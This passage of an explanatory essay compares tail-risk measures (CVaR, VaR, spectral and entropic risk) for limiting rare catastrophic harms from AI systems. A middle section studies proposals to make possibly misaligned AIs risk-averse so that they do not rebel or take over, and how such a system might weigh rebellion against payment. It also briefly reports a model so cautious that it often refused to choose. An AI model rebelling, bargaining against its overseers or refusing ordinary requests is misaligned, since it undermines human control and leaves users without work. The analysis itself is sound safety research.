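Averaging absolute changes handles the coin flip but barely changes the penalty for a rare catastrophe. Only the measure in the last column allows some λ to permit the omelette and forbid the fire. That measure still depends on the chosen fraction, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything would score only 0.0001. Naiff and Goel compare the trade-off between value and impact to the one between return and risk, and suggest borrowing objectives from economics, but they report no experiments.

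Nayebi keeps the average and instead gives impact so much weight that no task reward can compensate for it. An impact penalty of size c prevails if

weight on impact × c > weight on task × 2B,

where B is the largest possible task reward. If c comes from a one-in-a-million chance of total loss and B is 1, impact needs more than two million times the weight of the task. The agent would then also refuse any task that certainly changed the auxiliary values by one part in a million. And if gains cancel the losses in a gamble, its penalty is zero and no weight can deter it.

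Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ during use. Their penalty sums the differences between the scores that a set of overseers, such as smaller models, give to an action and to a safe default. After each action, λ changes in proportion to the gap between the loss, a number from 0 to 1, and a target, much as a Lagrange multiplier changes with the gap between average cost and budget. They prove that the long-run average loss converges to at most the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the default action is harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it. If λ starts at zero, however, the bound allows at least one full loss, because λ rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend also monitoring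 individual actions.

A designer can also forbid irreversible actions instead of penalising them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, a system that blocks a language model's tool calls if their effects are hard to reverse. It blocks these calls whatever the reward and however small the chance of harm. But it first has to identify them, and the "destructive" labels on tools in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, are only advisory.

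## Deciding whether to rescale the cost or change the average

The two fixes for side-effect penalties, giving impact more weight and averaging over only the worst outcomes, apply to costs in general. A well-known theorem in decision theory suggests that the average doesn't need fixing, so a designer should consider whether it does before choosing a fix.

### The case for expected cost

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for preferences between gambles. *Completeness* requires a person to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A with a small enough chance of C instead is still better than B. *Independence* requires that if A is better than B, a coin flip between A and another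 gamble D is better than a coin flip between B and D, and likewise for any other odds. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles by their expected *utility*, where utility is a number attached to each outcome. *Disutility* is utility with the sign reversed.

The person's own preferences fix these numbers. Suppose a harmless run has a disutility of 0 and an ordinary fault has a disutility of 100. The designer asks what chance of catastrophe would be exactly as bad as a guaranteed fault. If the answer is one in 10,000, the catastrophe has a disutility of 100/0.0001 = 1,000,000. The running example uses these costs, so on this reading they already include everything that makes the catastrophe bad. Someone who objects to a change that removes all faults but doubles the chance of catastrophe must then think that 1,000,000 is too low, and has no grounds for rejecting the average.

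On this view, the failures described so far have other causes. The cost scale can be wrong, as when Safe RLHF scores an insult and instructions for a weapon alike because both are certainly harmful. The probabilities can also be wrong, as when they are estimated from 10,000 recorded runs that contain no catastrophe. In other cases, the mean is infinite. Averaging over only the worst outcomes doesn't fix a bad cost scale or account for a catastrophe that is missing from the data.

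However, the axioms support subtracting a fixed multiple of mean cost from mean reward, not setting a limit on mean cost. Suppose the limit is 2, and a designer must choose between a policy with a reward of 10 and no cost and one with a reward of 20 and a certain cost of 4. The limit rules out the second policy. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the system runs at all. The second policy then has a mean cost of 2, which meets the limit, and its mean reward is 10, compared with 5 for the first, so the designer chooses it. Adding the same coin flip to both options has reversed the choice, which violates the independence axiom. A designer who insists on a hard limit on mean cost therefore can't reject CVaR merely because it breaks the axioms, since the limit breaks them too.

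### Making catastrophes count for more

The simplest repair is to rescale the cost so that large harms count disproportionately more, and then take the average as before. The philosopher Lara Buchak explains the same idea for gains in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. Under expected utility theory, someone who prefers $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100 must value the first $50 more than the second, so risk aversion is equivalent to diminishing marginal utility. For harms, the counterpart is a disutility that grows faster than the raw cost, such as the square of the cost.

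With squared costs, faults in the running example contribute 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the expected disutility, and catastrophes contribute 0.000001 × 1,000,000² = 1,000,000. A change that removes the faults but doubles the chance of catastrophe now nearly doubles the expected disutility.

Rescaling the cost to grow more steeply can turn a finite mean into an infinite one. Squaring a Pareto cost with a tail index of 1.5 halves the index to 0.75, and the mean is infinite for any index of 1 or below. An exponential disutility has an infinite mean for every heavy-tailed cost.

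The cost curve also has to give reasonable trade-offs at every scale. Buchak describes a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who, however rich, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If diminishing marginal utility is the whole explanation, this person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. A designer who shapes the cost curve to reflect caution about small faults may therefore get absurd trade-offs for large ones. Asking about catastrophes directly is a safer way to set the curve.

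### Changing how the costs are averaged

Buchak thinks that expected utility theory treats two different reasons for caution as one. Suppose Alice and Bob both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by diminishing marginal utility, but that explanation is correct only for Alice.

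Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* adds a *risk function* r for people like Bob. With two outcomes, the value of a gamble is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth 0.25 × 100 = $25. For more outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst and adds each step up, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. A gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, and $2 or $4 with probability 1/4 each, is worth 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = $1.375, against an average of $2.

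CVaR fits the same formula, with utility equal to minus the cost and a risk function that is 0 up to p = 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1. Because the function is flat at first, improving only outcomes outside the worst fraction α does not change CVaR.

This table compares the two versions of the running example under several rules. It includes a cost capped at 10,000, since bounding the cost is another way to rescale it.

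| Rule | Running example | No faults, double the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of squared cost | 1,000,100 | 2,000,000 |
| Mean cost, capped at 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Risk-weighted cost, r(p) = p² | 3.99 | 4.00 |

Changing the average has surprisingly little effect here. Using r(p) = p² roughly doubles the weight of every small chance of harm, for faults as much as for catastrophes. To favour the system with fewer catastrophes, the risk function would have to rise steeply only very close to p = 1, where a one-in-a-million catastrophe makes a difference. The cap makes matters worse, because it favours the system that is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

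### What CVaR gives up

Suppose a designer uses CVaR with α = 0.5 and must choose between a certain cost of 9 and an even chance of 10 or 0. Every outcome in the worst half of the gamble costs 10, so its CVaR is 10 and the designer takes the certain 9. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the designer faces the chosen option or no cost at all. The certain 9 becomes an even chance of 9 or 0, with a CVaR of 9. The gamble becomes a 25% chance of 10, so its worst half is split evenly between 10 and 0, and the designer now prefers it because its CVaR is only 5.

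| | Certain 9 | Even chance of 10 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 9 | 10 |
| CVaR after mixing with zero cost | 9 | 5 |
| Mean | 9 | 5 |
| Mean after mixing with zero cost | 4.5 | 2.5 |

This violates independence, since the coin flip added the same thing to both options. The mean prefers the gamble in both cases.

Buchak responds that independence is too strong a requirement. She starts from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utilities can produce both preferences, because the first requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be less than 0.1 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be more. A risk function that gets steeper as p approaches 1 can produce both.

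Buchak argues that these people are not confused. To decide how to pursue their aims, people must judge how good and how likely each outcome is, and also how much of a guaranteed minimum to give up for a chance at something better. She sees no reason why rationality should dictate one answer to that last question. In her theory, the value of changing one outcome may depend on where it ranks among the possible outcomes. She compares this to taking $20 from one person to give $10 to another, which might be acceptable if the money goes from the best-off to the worst-off but not the other way round. Her axioms require consistent trade-offs among gambles that rank the same events in the same order. They also give the person stable probabilities, so someone can give the worst case extra weight without believing it is more likely.

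The main reply is that people who give up independence can lose money for nothing. Thornley and MacAskill (2026) give this in *Risk-Averse AIs* as a reason to avoid theories like Buchak's, since expected utility is immune to the usual "money pumps". The CVaR example shows how a pump works. An agent holds the mixed version of the certain 9, with a CVaR of 9. It pays 0.5 to swap this for the mixed gamble, which lowers its CVaR to 5.5. If the coin then lands on no cost, the agent has paid 0.5 for nothing. Otherwise it faces an even chance of 10 or 0, and pays another 0.5 to swap that for a certain 9, which it would have had without trading. An agent that foresees this can refuse the first swap, but then it can't follow the plan it ranked highest, because its ranking changes over time.

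Thornley and MacAskill also mention an argument from repetition, which applies to many kinds of risk aversion. Suppose the CVaR designer faces the original choice twice. Taking the certain cost both times costs 18 in total. Taking the gamble both times costs 20 with probability 25%, 10 with probability 50% and 0 with probability 25%. The worst half of these outcomes averages 15, which is less than 18, so the designer accepts the two gambles together despite refusing a single one.

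Both replies are serious for an agent that applies CVaR afresh to every decision. They matter less to an auditor who fixes one policy in advance and measures its tail once over a stated period, because nobody gets a chance to trade partway through. But the auditor must state the period, because a rule for single runs can favour a different policy than a rule for totals.

Whether to use CVaR also depends on where the cost figures came from. If they are repair bills or numbers of injuries, the designer still has to add any special concern about bad outcomes, either by rescaling the cost or by changing the average. If they came from asking people what chance of catastrophe they would accept, the answers may already include that concern, in which case applying CVaR would count it twice.

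### Infinite means and Weitzman's dismal theorem

Changing the average does not help if the mean cost is infinite. CVaR and risk-weighted costs whose risk function gets steeper towards 1 are never below the mean, so they are infinite too.

An infinite mean also conflicts with the continuity axiom, which requires that a small enough chance of a bad gamble be acceptable in exchange for a benefit. If a gamble has infinite expected disutility, so does any chance of facing it, and no benefit could justify even a one-in-a-trillion chance. Anyone who applies the axioms to gambles with unlimited harms must therefore use a disutility with an upper limit.

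The economist Martin Weitzman argued that such cases can arise from ordinary ignorance. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), he shows that uncertainty about the structure of a system fattens the tails of forecasts, even after Bayesian learning from data. Suppose some quantity follows a bell curve. If its mean and standard deviation are known, the chance of a value ten standard deviations above the mean is less than one in 10²³. If both have to be estimated from ten observations, with no other information, the chance of a value ten estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is about three in a million. The forecast now has a power-law tail, which gets thinner with more data but remains a power law. If disutility grows exponentially with the quantity, expected disutility is infinite however much data there is.

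Weitzman called his result the *dismal theorem*. As Nordhaus (2010) summarizes it, under certain conditions society's expected loss from unlikely but severe events is indefinitely large, so cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply. According to Weitzman, fat tails can easily outweigh the effect of discounting in climate policy.

The conditions concern both the uncertainty and society's aversion to risk. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but concludes that the conditions are limited and exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. In the bell-curve example, either a thinner tail or a ceiling on disutility makes the mean finite. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and Weitzman (2011) says he is "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to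 the technicalities. It is reasonable to leave the dispute there, because even a finite mean can depend heavily on assumptions, as the mean of the Pareto cost depended on its assumed ceiling. Another assumption is the steepness of the cost curve. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, Weitzman asks how much economists mislead themselves by using the conventional quadratic damages function, which squares the change in temperature much as the example above squared the cost.

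### What a cap costs

Capping the cost guarantees a finite mean, but it makes all harms above the cap count the same, as clipped rewards and bounded impact penalties also do. Once a system reaches the cap in a run, it has no incentive to prevent further harm.

A cap can also lead the system to gamble with large harms. Suppose it must choose between a certain harm of 1,000,000 and a 99% chance of a harm of one billion. With a cap of 1,000,000, the expected cost is 1,000,000 for the certain harm and 990,000 for the gamble, so the system chooses the gamble. A smooth ceiling causes the same problem more gradually, because each further unit of harm adds less to the cost than the one before.

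The cap has no effect if it is at or above the worst possible harm, but few designers know what that is. A designer who sets the cap lower needs a separate limit on the probability that the harm reaches it.

### Making an AI cautious about its own resources

In June 2026, Thornley and MacAskill proposed rescaling for a different purpose. They want developers to train AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power, as a safeguard in case a system turns out *misaligned* (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Such a system might rebel because it has nothing to lose. Developers could pay it to cooperate, but a system that maximizes expected resources and estimates a 50% chance of taking over the universe would require more than half the universe as payment.

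They recommend *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Here α is not a tail mass but the degree of risk aversion, and their main example uses 0.01 per dollar. Utility can't exceed 1, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to the AI than a few hundred dollars.

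Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability 50% and leave it with nothing otherwise. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

which holds for a payment of about $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about ten cents a day. If the AI puts the chance of payment at 90%, $82 is enough. If it thinks a successful rebellion is at least as likely as payment, no sum is enough. With α = 0.000001, it would be nearly neutral about gambles of $1,000 but would still accept $3.94 million to cooperate. Too much risk aversion is dangerous in another way, since the AI would rather steal a small sum with near certainty than earn a larger one with a moderate chance.

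CARA also avoids the objections in the two replies to Buchak. It is a form of expected utility, so it satisfies the axioms. If a CARA agent rejects a gamble once, it also rejects any number of independent repetitions. With α = 0.01, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to the agent, and two such gambles are worth about $76, so it prefers a certain $40 per gamble in both cases. Its choices also don't depend on its wealth, so trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns.

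This differs from a tail constraint on harm because the utility function depends on the AI's wealth, not on the damage it does. Suppose an action earns such an AI one cent and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that costs other people 1,000,000 and the AI nothing. An AI guided only by its attitude to resources would take that action. Its caution makes deliberate rebellion less attractive but doesn't limit the average, the tail or the probability of accidental harm. A developer can link the AI's payment to harm, much as hedge funds use bonuses to influence how much risk their traders take, but then safety depends on detecting the harm. Tail methods for language models instead target the outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, that trains a model to do better on its lowest-scoring responses to reduce rare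 but harmful ones.

### Objections to the proposal

The most important doubt is whether risk aversion would carry over from training to a real opportunity to rebel. Developers can offer an AI small gambles, but not a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes choices and then asked it about stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", about 2% of the time. Training raised this to about 70% with the best methods and 39% with the weakest. The effect is large, but a safeguard that fails about 30% of the time is weak, and the model was answering hypothetical questions.

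Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if the description were always present. When the test's format changed, the best of the resulting Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. On two Gemma models, older training methods did as well or better, and character training made the larger one too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate reward.

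Developers can't count on the trait appearing by itself. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that newer models mostly choose the option with the higher expected value. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. The tests used only even odds, so they don't show how any model treats a tiny chance of disaster. The tests also can't separate an attitude to risk from a lack of use for more money, as Mikaelson and colleagues point out. This is Buchak's distinction between Bob and Alice.

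If imperfect training leaves an AI following CARA with some noise, the AI may not be as cautious when rich as when poor. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) examines economic models of choice that add random noise to CARA. If every outcome improves by the same large amount, these models predict that the people most inclined to play safe become the least inclined, because utility flattens out. With α = 0.01, adding $1,000 to every outcome makes all differences in utility about 22,000 times smaller, so even slight noise determines the choice. The same arithmetic would apply to a noisy AI. Even with no initial wealth, the largest possible payment in the main example puts cooperation ahead by only 0.01 on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

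Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method fails for an AI that is nearly certain of success. They think developers could still gain a lot from paying earlier systems, for example to reveal their misalignment or do safety research. This assumes that the earlier systems trust the offer more than their own chances of success, so Thornley and MacAskill want developers to build a public record of paying.

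A last objection is that CARA utility gives extreme weight to catastrophes, because it has an upper limit but no lower one. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. With α = 0.01 per paperclip, it gives up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. If it cared about human welfare in the same way, it might refuse useful instructions because of tiny risks, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

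Paying the AI helps somewhat, because it could spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. If the AI is 90% sure that it could still receive and spend the money in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that raise the risk up to about tenfold. To tolerate a thousandfold rise, it would have to be 99.9% sure. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise developers to combine CARA with following instructions within set limits, rather than with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

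## Choosing a tail-risk measure

A designer who wants to limit the bad end of the cost distribution must choose how to measure it. VaR and CVaR are the best-known measures, but there are several others, and some of these are infinite for costs whose CVaR is finite. The tail mass α matters as much as the measure, because if α is too large, CVaR equals the mean multiplied by a constant.

### Limiting a probability

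A *chance constraint* allows the cost to exceed a level x with probability at most α:

P(cost above x) ≤ α.

Requiring that the cost exceed x with probability at most α is equivalent to requiring that VaR at tail mass α be at most x. This constraint works for every distribution, because the probability is finite even when the mean is not. For example, a Pareto cost with tail index 0.7 and a minimum of 1 has an infinite mean, but its VaR at a tail mass of 0.01 is about 720.

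However, the constraint does not limit the size of costs above x. In the running example, VaR is 0 at a tail mass of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01, 0.0001 or one in a million. These values would be the same if the catastrophe cost a trillion. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this a "very serious shortcoming" of VaR. They also object that VaR can jump when α changes slightly. In the example, it jumps from 100 to 1,000,000 as soon as α falls below one in a million.

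A limit on VaR can encourage people to risk rare, large losses. Suppose a trader must keep VaR at zero for a tail mass of 1%. The trader can sell insurance against an event with a probability of 0.9%, collect the premium and owe a billion if the event happens. VaR stays at zero however large the payout is, because the probability of paying it is below 1%.

### Calculating CVaR

CVaR does depend on the size of the payout. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that it is the solution of a simple minimization problem:

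CVaR = min over z of [z + E[max(cost − z, 0)] / α].

Raising z by 1 adds 1 to the first term and reduces the second by about P(cost above z)/α. Raising z therefore lowers the total as long as the cost exceeds z with probability greater than α. The minimum is at VaR, where the formula gives VaR plus 1/α times the expected excess over VaR. In the running example with α = 0.01, the best z is 100. Only the catastrophe costs more than that, by 999,900, so the expected excess is 0.9999 and CVaR is 100 + 0.9999/0.01 = 199.99.

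The formula lets a designer optimize the decision and z together, without calculating VaR first. If the cost is a convex function of the decision and the set of allowed decisions is convex, the joint problem is convex, so any local minimum is global. VaR has no comparable formula and can have many local minima.

The formula also makes "the average cost beyond VaR" precise when many runs have the same cost. With α = 0.1, VaR in the running example is 0. The average of all costs strictly above 0 is about 200, the average of all costs of at least 0 is 2, and CVaR is 20. An auditor who reports the average cost of the harmful runs as CVaR therefore overstates it by a factor of about ten.

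### Adding risks together

In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms for *coherent* risk measures. *Monotonicity* means that if one system never costs more than another, its risk is no greater. *Translation* means that adding a fixed cost c raises the risk by c. *Positive homogeneity* means that multiplying every cost by a positive factor multiplies the risk by the same factor. *Subadditivity* means that the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks. CVaR satisfies all four. Embrechts and Wang identify subadditivity as the key property that distinguishes coherent measures from VaR, and connect it to the benefits of diversification.

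Suppose two independent systems each cause a cost of 100 with probability 0.8%. At a tail mass of 0.01, each has a VaR of 0. But the chance that at least one fails is about 1.6%, so the VaR of their total cost is 100. A developer could therefore pass a VaR limit by splitting one risky system into two and having each audited separately. CVaR is 80 for each system and about 101 for their total cost, well below the 160 from adding the two separate CVaRs.

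If the two systems are copies that always fail together, the total cost is 200 with probability 0.8%, and its CVaR is 160. The reduction from pooling disappears, as it should. In general, CVaR is additive for *comonotonic* risks, meaning costs that rise and fall together (Wang and Zitikis, 2020).

Pooling can increase risk, even when the risks are independent. For two independent Pareto costs with the same tail index a, the chance that their average exceeds a high level is about 2^(1−a) times the chance that a given one of them does. This factor is greater than 1 when the index is below 1, so sharing the risks makes extreme losses more likely for everybody. VaR then correctly shows that the pool is riskier, while CVaR is infinite both before and after pooling.

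### Why bank regulators changed measures

Banks must hold capital against trading losses, and for years the international rules, written by the Basel Committee, based the amount on VaR. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) gives two objections that follow from the weakness described above: VaR does not capture "tail risk", and the rules gave banks an incentive to take on such risk. It proposes replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the banking term for CVaR, at a tail mass of 2.5%.

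For normally distributed losses, this change makes almost no difference. The average of the worst 2.5% is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and VaR at a tail mass of 1% is 2.33. The two differ noticeably only when the tail is fatter than a normal distribution's. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that when losses are normal and a requirement on returns is binding, the same portfolio minimizes VaR, CVaR and variance.

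The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change and estimated that the whole revised framework would raise capital requirements for market risk by about 22% at the median. The framework also requires banks to calibrate their models to periods of market stress and to allow for the time it takes to sell illiquid assets, so the increase can't be attributed to expected shortfall alone. The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, which replaced the 2016 version, kept expected shortfall. Adoption is uneven, and the European Commission is waiting to see how the United States and Britain implement the standards, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026).

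The regulators' experience is good evidence against relying on VaR when the people subject to the limit can choose their risks. It is weaker evidence for using CVaR to limit catastrophes. CVaR helps determine how much capital a bank needs to absorb trading losses, but no reserve can absorb a permanent harm in the same way.

### CVaR as a worst-case mean

CVaR has a second formula, its *dual form*. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give it for rewards. For costs, it is

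CVaR = max Σ Q(i) × cost(i), over all distributions Q with Q(i) ≤ P(i)/α for every outcome i.

CVaR is the highest expected cost that can result from changing the probabilities of outcomes, if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely. The maximum comes from raising the probabilities of the costliest outcomes to this limit first, just as a quantilizer does with the highest-scoring actions. The worst fraction α of outcomes then has all the probability, so CVaR is their average cost.

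The dual form suggests a way to choose α. A designer who suspects that the true probabilities of harm may be up to ten times the estimates can set α to 0.1, and CVaR is then the highest mean cost consistent with that suspicion. But multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, so if a model omits the catastrophe, CVaR omits it at every tail mass. In the running example, if the model includes only the faults, CVaR is 100 at a tail mass of 0.01 and still 100 at one in a million.

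### When CVaR is only a tighter budget

Suppose the only harm has size L and probability p, and p is below α. The worst fraction α of runs then contains every harmful run plus some harmless ones, so

CVaR = pL/α.

If the total probability of all kinds of harm is at most α, and the cost is zero when no harm occurs, CVaR at level α is the mean cost divided by α. A limit of 20 on CVaR at α = 0.1 is then equivalent to a limit of 2 on the mean, and any two such systems with equal means have equal CVaRs.

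The running example shows how small α has to be before CVaR adds anything:

| Tail mass α | CVaR, running example | CVaR, no faults and double the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 199.99 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1,099.90 | 2,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,099 | 20,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,090 | 200,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two systems differ noticeably only if α is well below 1%, the probability of an ordinary fault. The worst fraction α of outcomes is then too small to include all the faults, so removing them doesn't fully offset the extra catastrophes. When α is one in a million, the difference disappears again because the worst fraction consists entirely of catastrophes in both systems.

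A CVaR limit of B also bounds the probability of a given catastrophe no more tightly than a mean budget of αB does. If the catastrophe costs K, which is more than B, the CVaR limit implies that its probability is at most αB/K, and Markov's inequality gives the same bound for the mean budget. For B = 20, α = 0.1 and K = 1,000,000, the mean budget is 2 and both bounds are two in a million.

CVaR is more informative about frequent harms. It was useful in Tetteh and Fleming's audit of navigation robots because bad episodes were common enough to fill much of the worst tenth.

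### What this means for quantilizers

The quantilizer's density-ratio cap, P(a) ≤ p(a)/q, is the constraint in the dual form with α = q. The highest expected cost of any policy that satisfies this cap is therefore exactly the CVaR of the base cost at tail mass q, whereas the quantilizer's usual bound only roughly approximates this maximum. A quantilizer reaches the maximum if the score happens to rank actions from most to least harmful.

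This assumes that the action determines the cost. If chance also affects the cost, the CVaR of the base cost is still an upper limit, but the quantilizer may be unable to reach it because it can select actions but not their outcomes.

The usual bound of 1/q times the base mean is never lower than this CVaR and can be much higher. For a Pareto cost with tail index a and a minimum of 1,

CVaR at tail mass q = a/(a − 1) × (1/q)^(1/a),

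since the cost exceeds (1/q)^(1/a) with probability q, and costs above any threshold average a/(a − 1) times that threshold. With q = 0.01, the figures are:

| Tail index | Base mean | Usual bound, mean/q | Worst possible expected cost | Share of the usual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 150 | 7.0 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 300 | 65 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1,100 | 724 | 66% |

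If the cost is exponential with a mean of 1, selecting the most harmful 1% of actions raises the expected cost to only 5.6, far below the usual bound of 100. A designer who knows that the tail is light can therefore choose a smaller q. With heavy tails, the increase is close to the hundredfold maximum. In the running example, the expected cost reaches 199.99 against a bound of 200, because the selected fraction excludes almost every run with zero cost.

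The same argument limits the quantilizer's own tail. Its CVaR at tail mass β is the worst mean after increasing its probabilities by a factor of up to 1/β, and those probabilities are already up to 1/q times the base probabilities. The combined factor is at most 1/(βq), so

quantilizer's CVaR at β ≤ base CVaR at βq.

With q and β both at 0.01, the limit in the running example is the base CVaR at 0.0001, which is 10,099. The worst quantilizer reaches this limit by causing a catastrophe once in 10,000 runs and a fault in all the others. Catastrophes then make up 1% of its worst 1% of runs, and the average over those runs is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 10,099. An auditor who wants to limit the quantilizer's worst 1% of runs therefore needs to know the worst 0.01% of what the trusted operators do.

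### Weighting the whole distribution

CVaR gives equal weight to all runs in the worst fraction and none to the rest. A *spectral risk measure* can vary the weight more gradually:

risk = ∫ φ(u) × Q(u) du, from u = 0 to 1.

Here Q(u) is the cost at percentile u, so Q(0.99) is the cost that 99% of runs do not exceed. The weight φ(u) is never negative, never falls as u rises and averages 1. Every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail masses, counting the mean as CVaR at a tail mass of 1. These are some of the weights that Chittepu and colleagues list, applied to the running example:

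| Measure | Weight φ(u) | Largest weight | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 10 for the worst tenth, otherwise 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Linear | 2u | 2 | 3.99 |
| Exponential, λ = 10 | λe^(λu)/(e^λ − 1) | 10 | 19.5 |
| Power, λ = 99 | (1 + λ)u^λ | 100 | 163 |

The linear weight is Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² in another notation. The power weight describes best-of-n sampling with n = 1 + λ. If the score ranks responses from most to least harmful, best-of-100 picks the most harmful of 100 responses. Its expected cost in the running example is then about 163, compared with 200 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

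Smooth weights have the same problem with rare events. For a sufficiently rare harm, the measure is close to the largest weight times that harm's contribution to the mean, so the result is again only a tighter budget. A weight that grows without bound does better. With φ(u) = 1/(2√(1 − u)), the risk is about 1,010 for the running example and about 1,414 for the system without faults, so the measure is lower for the system with fewer catastrophes, and the designer doesn't have to choose a tail mass. However, it's infinite for a Pareto cost with an index of 2 or less, even when the mean is finite.

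### Entropic risk

*Entropic risk* gives large costs exponentially more weight:

risk = (1/t) × log E[e^(t × cost)].

Entropic risk has a positive parameter t that sets the degree of caution. The measure approaches the mean cost as t goes to zero and the worst-case cost as t goes to infinity. It is the certain cost that someone with exponential disutility would find as bad as the uncertain cost, so it satisfies the independence axiom, which CVaR violates.

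Choosing t is difficult when harm is rare and large. In the running example, the risk is 2.7 with t = 0.000001, about 2,180 with t = 0.00001 and about 309,000 with t = 0.00002. The last step doubles t but multiplies the risk by more than 100. t also depends on the unit of cost, so a designer who switches from dollars to cents must divide it by 100.

*Entropic value at risk* (EVaR) replaces t with a level α. For costs, the definition that Hau and colleagues use becomes

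EVaR = min over t of (1/t) × [log E[e^(t × cost)] + log(1/α)].

EVaR is also a worst-case mean, but over all distributions whose KL divergence from the original is at most log(1/α). It therefore gives the worst-case expected cost under a KL budget, as CVaR does for a quantilizer. Its formula is the Donsker–Varadhan bound for a KL budget of log(1/α), minimized over t.

With α = 0.01, the running example has a CVaR of 200 but an EVaR of about 381,000. The two measures differ because CVaR caps probability ratios at 100, which lets the chance of catastrophe rise from one in a million to one in 10,000, whereas EVaR's KL budget of log 100, or 4.6 nats, lets it rise to 38%.

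Both entropic measures depend on the exponential moment, so they rule out any system whose cost has an unbounded heavy tail, however small the cost's scale. A finite estimate from a sample of such a cost depends on the largest value that happened to be in the sample.

### Comparing entire distributions

*First-order stochastic dominance* compares two systems' costs without requiring a choice of weights. One system's cost is stochastically smaller than another's if, for every level x, it is no more likely to exceed x. The stochastically smaller cost is then no riskier under every measure in this section that satisfies monotonicity. The comparison also works when the means are infinite.

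Dominance leaves many pairs of systems unranked. In the running example, removing the faults makes costs above 50 less likely, but doubling the chance of catastrophe makes costs above 1,000 more likely. Neither system dominates, so the designer still has to decide how to trade faults against catastrophes.

To get around this, Chittepu and colleagues add up the improvements over all percentiles. Their training constraint compares a new language model with a reference model and requires the cost reductions to total at least κ, without counting increases at other percentiles. The change from the running example to the system without faults has total reductions of 0.9999 and total increases of 0.9999, so it satisfies the constraint with κ = 0.9 even though it doubles the chance of catastrophe. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on how large the increases are, and say that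 these typically approach zero near the end of training. With rare harms, a designer would need to check the increases separately.

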